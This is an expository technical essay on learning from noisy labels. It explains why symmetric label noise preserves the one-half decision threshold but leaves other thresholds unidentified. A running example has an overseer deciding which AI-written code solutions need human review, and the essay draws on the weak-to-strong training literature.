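# Why Label Noise Preserves Only the One-Half Threshold, and Which Decisions That Breaks

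## Posteriors, thresholds and noisy labels

Label noise is error in the labels used to train a machine-learning model. A classifier trained on such labels usually returns an answer and a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the answer is right. Under some kinds of label noise, a classifier can pick the right answer as often as any classifier could, even though that number is wrong for almost every input. Whether this matters depends on how people use the number.

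Suppose an AI model writes solutions to programming problems, and another model, the student, judges whether each solution is acceptable. The student learned from 100,000 solutions that a supervisor had marked 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. The supervisor might be a hurried contractor or a smaller model, and some of the marks are wrong. An overseer wants to put solutions straight into use if the student's confidence that they are acceptable is 0.95 or higher, and have a human read the rest. For this to be safe, about 95% of the solutions rated 0.95 have to be acceptable. But the student learned from the supervisor's marks, so at best a rating of 0.95 means that the supervisor would have marked 95% of such solutions as acceptable.

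Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, train students on three yes-or-no tasks with fallible labels: which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematical answer is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct.

### Posteriors and thresholds

Each case x is a solution together with its problem. The clean posterior η(x) is the probability that the true label is 1. Each solution is either acceptable or not, but η(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the student works from a limited description of the case, which acceptable and unacceptable cases can share. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that the observed label, given by the supervisor and possibly wrong, is 1. As the data grow, a sufficiently flexible student that fits the observed labels with a standard loss function gets closer to η̃. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often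 the answers are right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This student can be perfectly calibrated against the observed labels but badly calibrated against the true ones.

A decision compares the posterior η(x) with a threshold t. If the only goal is to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold is t = 1/2, which picks the likelier label. Answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x), so 1 is the better answer exactly when η(x) exceeds 1/2. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier, and no classifier using the same information about each case makes fewer errors on average.

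Many decisions use a threshold other than one-half. If letting a bad solution through does nine times the harm of holding back a good one, the threshold is 0.9. The overseer above uses 0.95. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) considers a reviewer who can follow up only a fixed share of cases, and whose threshold is therefore whatever value leaves that share above it.

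The level set of t is the set of cases whose posterior equals t. It separates the cases that a decision treats differently, so applying t to the true posterior η requires knowing which side of the level set each case falls on. The student's labels determine the level sets of η̃, but the overseer needs those of η.

A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the kind observed, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Unlimited noisy labels identify η̃. Depending on what we assume about the noise, they may also identify η itself, or only which side of 0.9 η is on, or only which of two cases has the higher η.

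### The noise equation

The flip rate is the probability that the supervisor records the wrong label. It can depend on the true label, so there are two rates. ρ₁(x) is the probability that the supervisor records a 0 when the true label is 1, and ρ₀(x) is the probability that the supervisor records a 1 when the true label is 0.

An observed 1 can come about in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and the supervisor records it correctly, which has probability (1 − ρ₁(x))η(x), or the true label is 0 and the supervisor gets it wrong, which has probability ρ₀(x)(1 − η(x)). Adding these and collecting terms gives

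η̃(x) = ρ₀(x) + (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)) η(x).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the equation in this general form, where flip rates may depend on both the case and its true label.

Now suppose the supervisor is lenient, passing 30% of unacceptable solutions and rejecting 10% of acceptable ones. Within each group, the error rate is the same for every solution. Then ρ₀ = 0.3, ρ₁ = 0.1, and η̃ = 0.3 + 0.6η. A clean posterior of 0.8 barely changes, to 0.78. A clean posterior of 0.4 becomes 0.54, so the student now classifies the solution as acceptable, though it probably isn't. A solution that is certainly acceptable gets only 0.9, so no solution reaches the overseer's threshold of 0.95 and the human has to read them all. A clean posterior of 0.95 corresponds to a noisy rating of 0.87, but the overseer needs the flip rates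 to work this out.

With known flip rates one can run the equation backwards:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)).

This requires the two rates to sum to less than 1. If they sum to 1, η̃(x) = ρ₀(x) whatever η(x) is, and the label carries no information about the truth. Menon and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is below 1 for every case, and the same assumption applies from here on.

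The equation also appears in current training methods. One method in Wen and colleagues estimates, for each training example, the probability that the weak supervisor would output 1 if the true label were 1, and the probability that it would output 1 if the true label were 0. These probabilities are 1 − ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x). The method estimates them from features such as the supervisor's confidence, then combines them with the stronger model's prior for the label to produce corrected labels.

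### Kinds of noise

Without restrictions on ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x), the noise equation says very little about η, so the literature restricts them in various ways.

Here, noise is symmetric when the flip rate does not depend on the true label, so that ρ₀(x) = ρ₁(x) = f(x), and f(x) is below one half. The rate may still vary from case to case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. This noise is symmetric only if a blurry X-ray is as likely to be mislabelled when the patient has the disease as when the patient does not. Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends only on the true label. The lenient supervisor produces this kind of noise.

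Under monotone noise, η̃ is a strictly increasing function of η. Scott calls this posterior drift and proposes it as a model of human annotators in which an annotator is more likely to write 1 when the true label is more likely to be 1. The one-half condition requires that η(x) and η̃(x) always lie on the same side of one half. Symmetric noise always meets this condition, and noise with unequal flip rates also meets it if the errors never move a posterior across one half. The lenient supervisor's noise fails the condition because its errors move every clean posterior between 1/3 and 1/2 across one half.

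Terminology varies between papers. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), "symmetric" means one fixed flip probability for all cases. Menon and colleagues also use the word in that narrow sense. They call noise with a rate f(x) instance-dependent noise, a term that the benchmarking paper also applies to rates that vary with the true label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls the fixed-rate version random classification noise and covers case-dependent rates under Massart noise and Tsybakov noise. Under Tsybakov noise, the rate may approach one half, but a condition limits how common such cases are.

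Symmetry and monotonicity are separate assumptions, and neither implies the other. It is tempting to think that a supervisor with no bias towards either label must at least leave the ranking of cases alone. Menon and colleagues give a counterexample in which the flip rate is half the clean posterior, f(x) = η(x)/2. Substituting this into the noise equation gives η̃ = η(3/2 − η), which rises until η = 0.75 and then falls:

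| Clean posterior η | Flip rate f | Noisy posterior η̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

All three cases stay above one half, as they must under symmetric noise. But the student ranks the 0.7 case above the 0.9 case, and the 0.9 case level with the 0.6 case. Symmetric noise pulls every posterior towards one half, more strongly where the flip rate is higher, so a near-certain case with a high flip rate can end up below a doubtful case with a low one.

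The converse also fails, as the lenient supervisor example shows. The flip rates are unequal, so the noise is not symmetric, but η̃ = 0.3 + 0.6η is an increasing linear function of η and therefore preserves every ranking. Scott shows that the same is true for all class-conditional noise whose two flip rates sum to less than 1.

| Kind of noise | Flip rates | Always keeps the ranking? | Always meets the one-half condition? |
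|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate | the same for all cases and both labels, below 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Symmetric | f(x) for both labels, below 1/2 | no | yes |
| Class-conditional | constants ρ₀ and ρ₁, with a sum below 1 | yes | no |
| Monotone | any that make η̃ increase with η | yes | no |

### Uncertain cases and mislabelled cases

Suppose the student outputs 0.78 for a group of similar solutions. The lenient supervisor would produce that figure if 80% of them were acceptable, a perfect supervisor would if 78% were, and a supervisor who wrongly rejects 22% of acceptable solutions would if all were.

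These explanations differ in how much of the doubt comes from the cases themselves and how much from the supervisor. A case is uncertain in itself when its description leaves the true label open, for instance because the programming problem has two reasonable readings and the solution satisfies only one. A labelling error occurs when the supervisor gets the label wrong, for instance by missing a bug in the solution. More careful checking removes the error but not the ambiguity. Menon and colleagues and Scott both use "noise" only for what the labelling process adds to the uncertainty already in η, and the noise equation depends on this distinction.

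Labeling mistakes and ambiguity are hard to tell apart in real data. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a row of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, all officially labeled "cat". The share of human annotators who agreed with that label runs from 100% down to 4%, and for some of the pictures most annotators chose dog, frog or deer. The paper traces such disagreement partly to recoverable mistakes and partly to ambiguity that comes from subjective readings, vague instructions or poor images. The disagreement is visible only when each picture has several labels, and even those labels don't reveal its cause. Schmarje and colleagues use the average of the annotations to approximate the true label distribution, which is reasonable when the disagreement comes from blurry images. However, this treats all disagreement as ambiguity,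 and if the annotators share a misconception, the average contains it too.

Collecting more noisy labels of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that when flip rates do not vary with the case, the flip rates and the class distributions are not identified without further structural assumptions. Mixing a small share of class 0 cases into the true distribution of class 1 makes the classes overlap more, but a suitably altered set of flip rates can reproduce the same noisy data. Some of what counted as labelling error then counts as overlap, and no amount of such data can determine which account is correct.

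### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which humans have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, trained a large model on the small model's predictions for fresh examples, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels.

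The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the model trained on correct labels. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap for GPT-4 on language tasks, but only around a tenth on predicting which chat replies people prefer. They also point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and score 0. Even with finite data, the student can do worse than its supervisor, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

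According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents found a method that recovered 97% of the gap between two small models on chat preferences, compared with 23% for human researchers, but the method brought no significant gain on a production model. These scores measure how often the student picks the right label, which is a decision at t = 1/2. A student could therefore score 1 and still give the overseer a probability of 0.95 for a label whose true probability is different.

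There are four views of what the overseer can still learn from noisy labels. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the flip rates and in which decision they address.

- Noisy labels determine which answer is likelier, so anyone whose threshold is one half can ignore symmetric noise.
- Noisy labels determine no other threshold, because the position of every other border depends on flip rates that the labels do not reveal.
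- Noisy labels determine the ordering of cases when the noise is monotone, and for many decisions a correct ordering is enough.
- Noisy labels determine the whole clean posterior once someone has measured the flip rates, since the noise equation can then be solved for η.

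## The case for ignoring label noise when the threshold is one half

If the overseer only wants the likelier answer for each solution and the noise is symmetric, the student can train on the supervisor's marks as if they were true. This requires no clean labels and no estimate of the supervisor's error rate, which may vary from one solution to the next.

### The margin shrinks but keeps its sign

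Under symmetric noise both flip rates equal f(x), so the noise equation becomes η̃(x) = f(x) + (1 − 2f(x))η(x). Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) (η(x) − 1/2).

A posterior's margin is the posterior minus one half. Label noise multiplies this margin by 1 − 2f(x), which is positive and at most 1 because f(x) is below one half, so the noise can shrink the margin but can't change its sign. With a flip rate of 0.3, a clean posterior of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.38. With a flip rate of 0.49, 0.9 becomes 0.508, still above one half. A student that has learned η̃ exactly and answers 1 whenever η̃ exceeds one half therefore gives the same answers as the Bayes classifier for the true labels.

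This is how a student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose each solution's description determines whether it is acceptable, and the supervisor mislabels 30% of every kind of solution at random. Most labels on similar solutions are still right, so a student trained on enough of them makes no errors.

### From noisy regret to true regret

No real student learns η̃ exactly, so the argument also needs to cover students that are merely close. The regret of a classifier is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, the journal version of their 2016 preprint, prove that if noise is symmetric and no flip rate exceeds ρmax, then

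regret on true labels ≤ (regret on noisy labels) / (1 − 2ρmax).

The proof for error rates is short. Where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its probability of error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by |2η(x) − 1|, which is twice the margin. If η(x) = 0.9, for example, predicting 0 is wrong with probability 0.9, whereas predicting 1 is wrong with probability only 0.1. The true regret is the sum of these differences over the cases of disagreement, weighted by how common each case is. The noisy regret is the same sum with |2η̃(x) − 1| in place of |2η(x) − 1|, because the Bayes classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels. By the margin identity, each term in the noisy regret is at least 1 − 2ρmax times the matching term in the true regret.

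If ρmax is 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so a student within 2 points of the lowest possible error rate against the supervisor's marks is within 5 points of the lowest possible against the truth. If ρmax is 0.49, the factor is 50, and the same 2 points give a bound of 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound holds for any classifier, regardless of how it was trained, and implies that the true regret goes to zero as the noisy regret does.

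A bound that depends on the single worst flip rate is pessimistic. Menon and colleagues give a second bound that depends partly on the average of 1/(1 − 2f(x)), so a few very noisy cases have a limited effect on it. They illustrate it with a simulation of sixteen cases whose clean posteriors run from 1/16 to 1. The eighth case has a flip rate of 0.49, and the others share a rate between 0.1 and 0.4. Regret fell towards zero as the number of labels grew, and it was much smaller when the shared rate was low. But the simulation is a weak test of the claim about very noisy cases, because the eighth case has a clean posterior of exactly one half, where both answers are equally good, so its noise could not have added any regret.

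The more serious limitation is that the student must be flexible enough to represent the Bayes classifier or something near it. This matters less when the flip rate is the same ρ for all cases. Any classifier's error rate on noisy labels is then ρ plus (1 − 2ρ) times its true error rate, so the noise preserves the ordering of classifiers, and the best one available to a limited student is still the best. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* uses this to explain why choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on a noisy sample works. The required sample size depends on the noise rate, so the guarantee assumes that the learner has an upper bound on the rate, which it can get from a separate noisy sample.

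When the noise rate varies between cases, a limited student can choose the worse of two rules. Suppose it can only choose between rule A, which errs on a group containing 10% of the cases, and rule B, which errs on another group containing 15%. The supervisor labels the first group perfectly and mislabels 40% of the second. On the noisy labels, rule A has a regret of 10 points, but rule B has a regret of only 15 × (1 − 0.8) = 3 points, so the student chooses B, the worse rule. A student that could choose a rule that gets both groups right would do so, because that rule has no regret on either the true or the noisy labels.

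The training loss can also reduce the accuracy of a student model with limited capacity. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that linear models trained with a common family of convex losses can do little better than random guessing, even when the flip rate is constant.

### Unequal flip rates

Symmetric noise is sufficient for this argument, but it isn't always necessary. With separate flip rates for the two labels, the margin identity gains a second term:

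η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(η − 1/2) + (ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2.

Label noise shrinks the margin between the two answers and shifts it towards whichever label the supervisor favours. The more likely answer stays ahead as long as the shift doesn't outweigh the shrunken margin.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, turn this into an exact condition. Outside cases where η is exactly one half, the noise preserves the Bayes classifier if

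(ρ₁ − ρ₀) / ((2η − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)) < 1.

If the left side is always at most a* < 1, and the two flip rates always sum to at most 2ρ* < 1, then the true regret is at most the noisy regret divided by (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*). For symmetric noise the left side is zero, so a* can be 0 and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

The lenient supervisor, with ρ₀ = 0.3 and ρ₁ = 0.1, shrinks every posterior's margin and then shifts the posterior up by 0.1. This does no harm at one half if the solutions are clear enough. Suppose every solution has a clean posterior below 0.2 or above 0.6. The shift moves only solutions with clean posteriors between 1/3 and 1/2 across one half, and there are none in that range. Here a* is about 0.56 and 2ρ* is 0.4, so the regret bound holds with a factor of 3.75.

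Cannings and colleagues also show that the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training cases, still approaches the lowest possible error rate under such noise, and so does the support vector machine under mild conditions. Noise can even improve the nearest-neighbour classifier in some circumstances. Linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud, usually does not approach the lowest possible error rate, even when labels flip at a constant rate, unless the two classes are equally common. In their simulation with classes in a ratio of nine to one and 30% of labels flipped, its error rate stayed above the Bayes classifier's 7.0% however many labels it had. The true classes in that simulation were bell-shaped, but the observed classes were mixtures of the two, which the method cannot represent.

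Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume the one-half condition directly. They justify it with crowdsourcing, where workers' answers should be no worse than random guessing. This justification works if a correct answer is one that matches the likelier label, which is how they treat the true label, but not if it is one that matches the actual label of each solution. For example, the lenient supervisor is right at least 70% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable solutions, but still fails the one-half condition.

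Cai and Wei add a second assumption about how much of the margin remains after noise: |η̃ − 1/2| ≥ C |η − 1/2|^γ for some constant C. They call γ the relative signal exponent. Symmetric noise with flip rates capped at ρmax has γ = 1 and C = 1 − 2ρmax. A larger γ allows the noise to remove more of the signal near one half, where the margin is already small. Up to constant factors, n noisy labels are equivalent to n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) labels from the target distribution, where d is the number of features and β, at most 1, measures how smoothly the clean posterior varies. With two features and β = 1, 100,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 100,000 target labels if γ = 1, but only about 2,000 if γ = 2. A classifier trained on noisy labels still reaches the right answers eventually when γ = 2, but it needs many more labels.

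### Relative signal strength

All of these results assume that noisy and clean posteriors agree about the likelier label everywhere. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, drop this assumption and ask how much it costs when the posteriors disagree on some cases. They define the relative signal strength of a case, which with two labels is

M(x) = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative.

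The share of the margin that remains after the noise is 1 − 2f(x) when the noise is symmetric. For the lenient supervisor, this share is 0.27 at a clean posterior of 0.2 and 0 at a clean posterior of 0.4, where the noise reverses which answer is more likely.

Suppose κ is above zero and ε is the share of cases whose signal strength is at most κ. For any classifier, the true regret is at most ε plus the noisy regret divided by κ. Zhu and colleagues apply this bound to noise-ignorant training, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels without correcting for the noise. If the available classifiers include the best one for the noisy labels, the chosen classifier's expected true regret is at most ε plus a term of order 1/(κ√n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class.

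They also prove a lower bound. For any way of learning from n noisy labels, some problem with the same ε and κ leaves an expected regret of at least ε/2 plus a term of order 1/(κ√n). Noise-ignorant training is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case. The gap between ε and ε/2 remains because the lower bound allows for a learner that knows which cases have a weak signal and could guess at random on them.

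The optimality result is a worst-case result for learners who know nothing about the noise except how many cases have a weak signal. A learner who knows more can do better. For example, someone who knows the lenient supervisor's flip rates can compare the noisy posterior with 0.6 instead of 0.5 and recover the likelier answer every time. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses a small set of expert-checked labels to estimate a shifted threshold of this kind.

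Zhu and colleagues also show that, with two labels, symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the more likely label, and so the decision at one half, whatever the clean posterior is. If each case's description determines its true label, the two flip rates can differ as long as both are below one half. The lenient supervisor meets this condition, so its leniency causes errors only on solutions whose descriptions leave the true label in doubt.

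### Experiments

The first tests used artificial noise and simple models. In a 2016 preprint, Menon and colleagues tested the Isotron, a 2009 algorithm that alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a non-decreasing curve that turns the score into a probability. The algorithm doesn't need to know the curve's shape in advance, which is useful because label noise changes that shape. In the synthetic experiment, a straight line separated two classes of points, and labels near the line were the most likely to be flipped. After training on 5,000 noisy labels, the Isotron classified 99.46% of clean test cases correctly.

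The preprint then used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The task was to tell 6 from 7, after removing the examples that kept a straight line from separating them cleanly. The comparison was with ridge regression, a standard linear method:

| Labels flipped | Ridge regression accuracy | Isotron accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16.0% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| 30.0% | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| 39.5% | 0.826 | 0.877 |
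| 44.6% | 0.687 | 0.809 |

Both methods ignore the noise, and both lose very little accuracy with 16% of the labels wrong. Perfect accuracy was possible, so the accuracy of 0.877 with 39.5% of the labels wrong shows how far a finite sample can fall short of the guarantee when the margins are small. The 2018 journal version replaced these experiments with ones that used a different noise formula. At its highest noise setting, the Isotron reached 0.993 on the same digits and ridge regression reached 0.939. In both versions the researchers generated noise that satisfied their assumptions, so the results show that the theory works as described, but not that human labeling errors satisfy those assumptions.

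Zhu and colleagues studied human labelling errors using CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two standard photograph collections with labels from human annotators, many of them wrong. Training a large network from start to finish on such labels tends to make it memorise the errors. The researchers therefore took DINOv2, a network that had learned to represent images without any labels, and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, using the noisy labels without correcting for noise.

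On four of the five CIFAR-10N label sets, this method scored between 98.65% and 98.80%, about one point above the best method on the public leaderboard at the time. On CIFAR-100N it scored 83.17%, compared with 73.79% for the best competitor. It scored below the best competitor only on the noisiest CIFAR-10N label set, where 40% of the labels are wrong (95.71% compared with 96.34%).

Much of the lead probably comes from DINOv2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the overall accuracy to the quality of the features. The better evidence for ignoring noise is that accuracy fell by only about three points when 40% of the labels were wrong. They estimate that the noise changed the most likely label for at most about 4% of the images, which would explain the small loss.

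### Supervisors who are usually wrong

If the flip rate for some case exceeds one half, the factor 1 − 2f(x) is negative and the answer reverses. With f = 0.6, a clean posterior of 0.9 becomes 0.42, which is below one half. More labels don't help, because they only make the student more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

The supervisor's overall error rate is a poor indicator of this problem. Suppose 5% of solutions contain a subtle bug, and the supervisor passes 70% of these while mislabelling only 2% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 5.4%. If the descriptions determine the true labels, a student given unlimited labels from this supervisor gets every buggy solution wrong and everything else right, for an error rate of 5%. If the supervisor instead mislabelled 30% of every kind of solution, the student would make no errors.

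If a supervisor model always gives the same answer to the same input, the student sees that input too, and the input determines the true label, then the flip rate takes its extreme values, 1 wherever the supervisor errs and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring the noise then reproduces every error, the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues point out. The argument for ignoring noise applies only when the supervisor's errors vary among cases that look the same to the student, and whether real errors do so is an empirical question.

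### The lower bound of Im and Grigas

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions. They prove that for every learning method and any number of noisy labels, there is a problem where the two flip rates sum to at most ρ in every case and the expected regret is at least ρ/16. This lower bound is proportional to ρ/2, the cap on the average of the two flip rates.

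Their proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data. Take ρ = 0.4. Each world has three cases, a, b and c. The true label of a is always 1 and that of c is always 0. Case b makes up three quarters of the data, and the worlds differ only there:

| | Clean posterior of b | Supervisor's errors on b | Noisy posterior of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.625 | turns 20% of true 1s into 0s | 0.5 |
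| Second world | 0.375 | turns 20% of true 0s into 1s | 0.5 |

The right answer for b is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, but no amount of noisy data is enough to distinguish the two worlds. Any answer the student gives is therefore wrong in one of them, where it adds 25 percentage points of error on b.

The positive results differ from this one in assuming that, for a given case, the flip rate doesn't depend on the true label. In the first world, noise shrinks the margin of b to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and the supervisor's bias towards 0 shifts the posterior by exactly −0.1, which brings it to one half. Symmetric noise causes no such shift, so the noisy posterior can be one half only if the clean posterior was too, and then both answers are equally good. Im and Grigas note that their bound doesn't apply to symmetric noise. Cannings and colleagues show that weaker conditions than symmetry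 can preserve the likelier answer, but symmetry is what protects it when nobody knows the clean posterior.

Im and Grigas also don't recommend anything more elaborate than ignoring the noise. They prove that the noise adds at most 3ρ to the regret of training that ignores it, so without further assumptions no correction method can improve on such training by more than a constant factor.

Small departures from symmetry also do limited damage. As long as the two flip rates sum to less than 1, the asymmetry can reverse the decision only where |2η − 1| is at most |ρ₀ − ρ₁| / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). With flip rates of 0.22 and 0.18, that bound is about 0.07, so only solutions with clean posteriors between roughly 0.47 and 0.53 can be affected, and a reversal adds at most about 7 percentage points to a solution's chance of error.

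## The case that noisy labels determine no other threshold

The overseer plans to release a solution unread only if it has at least a 0.95 chance of being acceptable. The supervisor's marks don't contain enough information to carry out that plan, even if the noise is symmetric and the student has learned η̃ perfectly.

### How noise moves a threshold

Symmetric noise turns a clean posterior η into η̃ = f + (1 − 2f)η. For a given flip rate, a higher η always gives a higher η̃, so η exceeds a threshold t exactly when η̃ exceeds the value that the equation gives for η = t. Rearranged, this is a proposition in the 2016 preprint by Menon and colleagues:

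η(x) > t exactly when η̃(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

At t = 1/2 the factor 1 − 2t is zero and the flip rate drops out. At any other threshold it stays in, and the right cutoff for the student's rating depends on how often the supervisor mislabels that particular kind of solution. For the overseer's threshold of 0.95, the cutoffs are:

| Flip rate f | Cutoff for the student's rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
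| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 |

If the flip rate were the same everywhere and the overseer knew it, lowering the cutoff would be enough. When the flip rate varies, no single cutoff works. A solution rated 0.80 with a flip rate of 0.2 is certainly acceptable, while one rated 0.90 with a flip rate of 0 has a 10% chance of being bad. The overseer should release the first solution and hold back the second, even though the second is rated higher.

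Menon and colleagues conclude that their result for error rates doesn't extend to other measures of performance, such as the balanced error, which averages the error rates on the two classes. To minimise the balanced error, a classifier has to compare η with the overall share of true 1s. If 10% of solutions are acceptable, the threshold is 0.1 and the cutoff for the rating is 0.1 + 0.8f(x). With a single flip rate f, the share of observed 1s is also 0.1 + 0.8f, so it gives the cutoff directly. With varying flip rates, the observed share depends on the rates of all cases and gives the wrong cutoff for most of them.

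### Different worlds, identical labels

To show that no number of noisy labels can reveal f(x), we describe several worlds that would produce exactly the same observed data but call for different decisions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* calls this the method of induced distributions, a popular technique for proving that something can't be learned. Im and Grigas's two worlds work the same way but require a supervisor biased towards one label, whereas the worlds below all have symmetric noise.

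Suppose the student has seen unlimited labels, one per solution, and has found noisy posteriors between 0.2 and 0.8, none of them exactly one half. At least three worlds fit:

- There is no noise. The supervisor is always right, and η = η̃.
- The supervisor flips 20% of all labels at random. Solving the noise equation gives η = (η̃ − 0.2)/0.6.
- The description of each solution fully determines its true label, and all the doubt comes from the supervisor. The flip rate is then f = min(η̃, 1 − η̃), and η is 1 wherever η̃ is above one half and 0 wherever it is below.

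In each world the solutions are the same and the supervisor marks each kind of solution 1 with the same probability, so the data have the same distribution. The clean posteriors are quite different:

| World | η when η̃ = 0.70 | η when η̃ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Constant flip rate of 0.2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Fully determined labels | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the overseer should read both solutions if there is no noise, only the one rated 0.70 if the flip rate is 0.2, and neither if the labels are fully determined. The overseer can't find out which of these to do by collecting more marks of the same kind.

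The argument works for every threshold except one half. If t is between 1/2 and 1, a case whose noisy posterior is above one half but not above t has a clean posterior of at most t in the world without noise, and of 1 in the world with fully determined labels. Thresholds below one half work the same way with the labels swapped. For these thresholds, the argument fails only when no case has a noisy posterior in the corresponding range, because the two worlds then agree about every case.

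Assuming a constant flip rate f shrinks the disputed range but doesn't remove it. No posterior can exceed 1 − f, so if some ratings reach 0.8, f is at most 0.2. For t = 0.95, the cutoff must then lie between 0.77 and 0.95, which leaves solutions rated between 0.77 and 0.80 in dispute.

A different kind of data could distinguish the worlds. If two supervisors independently marked the same solution, their marks would always agree in the noise-free world and sometimes disagree in the others.

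### Monotone noise does not settle it

Even if the noise must also be monotone, a threshold such as 0.75 remains undetermined for the solution rated 0.70. The noise-free and constant-rate worlds both meet this requirement, since η̃ = η and η̃ = 0.2 + 0.6η are strictly increasing functions of η, but they put the solution's η on opposite sides of 0.75.

The world with fully determined labels satisfies only a weaker definition. Scott requires η̃ to be a strictly increasing function of η, but here the solutions rated 0.70 and 0.80 both have η = 1, and a function can't map 1 to two values. Menon and colleagues require only that a case with a higher clean posterior also have a higher noisy one, so cases with equal clean posteriors can have different noisy ones. Their boundary-consistent noise, in which the flip rate is highest for the cases that are hardest to tell apart, meets this requirement.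 The world with fully determined labels is an example, since its supervisor makes more mistakes on trickier solutions. Menon and colleagues consider such noise a reasonable model of human annotation, so the most extreme of the three worlds is also a fairly natural one.

Requiring the noisy posterior to be strictly increasing in the clean one doesn't determine the 0.95 threshold either. Suppose the clean odds η/(1 − η) are the fourth power of the noisy odds η̃/(1 − η̃), a strictly increasing relation that leaves one half in place. A rating of 0.70 then corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.967, and 0.80 to 0.996, so both solutions clear the threshold. Symmetric noise produces this relation with flip rates of about 0.29 and 0.20 for these two solutions, and no solution needs a rate above 0.375. The supervisor's marks would look the same if there were no noise at all. Strict monotonicity preserves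 the order of cases, which is enough for some decisions, but it doesn't determine where 0.95 falls in that order.

### What the labels still settle

Noisy labels do restrict η to a range. Solving the noise equation for the flip rate gives f = (η − η̃)/(2η − 1). If η̃ is above one half, this is a valid flip rate (at least 0 and below 1/2) exactly when η is in the interval [η̃, 1]. Every value in that interval remains possible. If η̃ is below one half, the interval is [0, η̃]. If η̃ is exactly one half, so is η.

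If the overseer knows that f never exceeds some cap F, the upper end comes down to (η̃ − F)/(1 − 2F), or stays at 1 if that is smaller:

| Noisy posterior | No known cap | f at most 0.2 | f at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

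Under symmetric noise, a high noisy confidence is therefore a safe lower bound on the true confidence. If the overseer ignores the noise and releases everything rated 0.95 or higher, each released solution has at least a 95% chance of being acceptable. But the human may read many solutions that didn't need checking. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* cites a similar 2023 result for class-conditional noise, where ignoring the noise kept the higher-priority error further below its limit than necessary and raised the other error.

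Without a cap, we can infer very little from low confidence. A solution rated 0.55 might have close to an even chance of being acceptable, or it might be certainly acceptable but of a kind the supervisor finds hard to judge.

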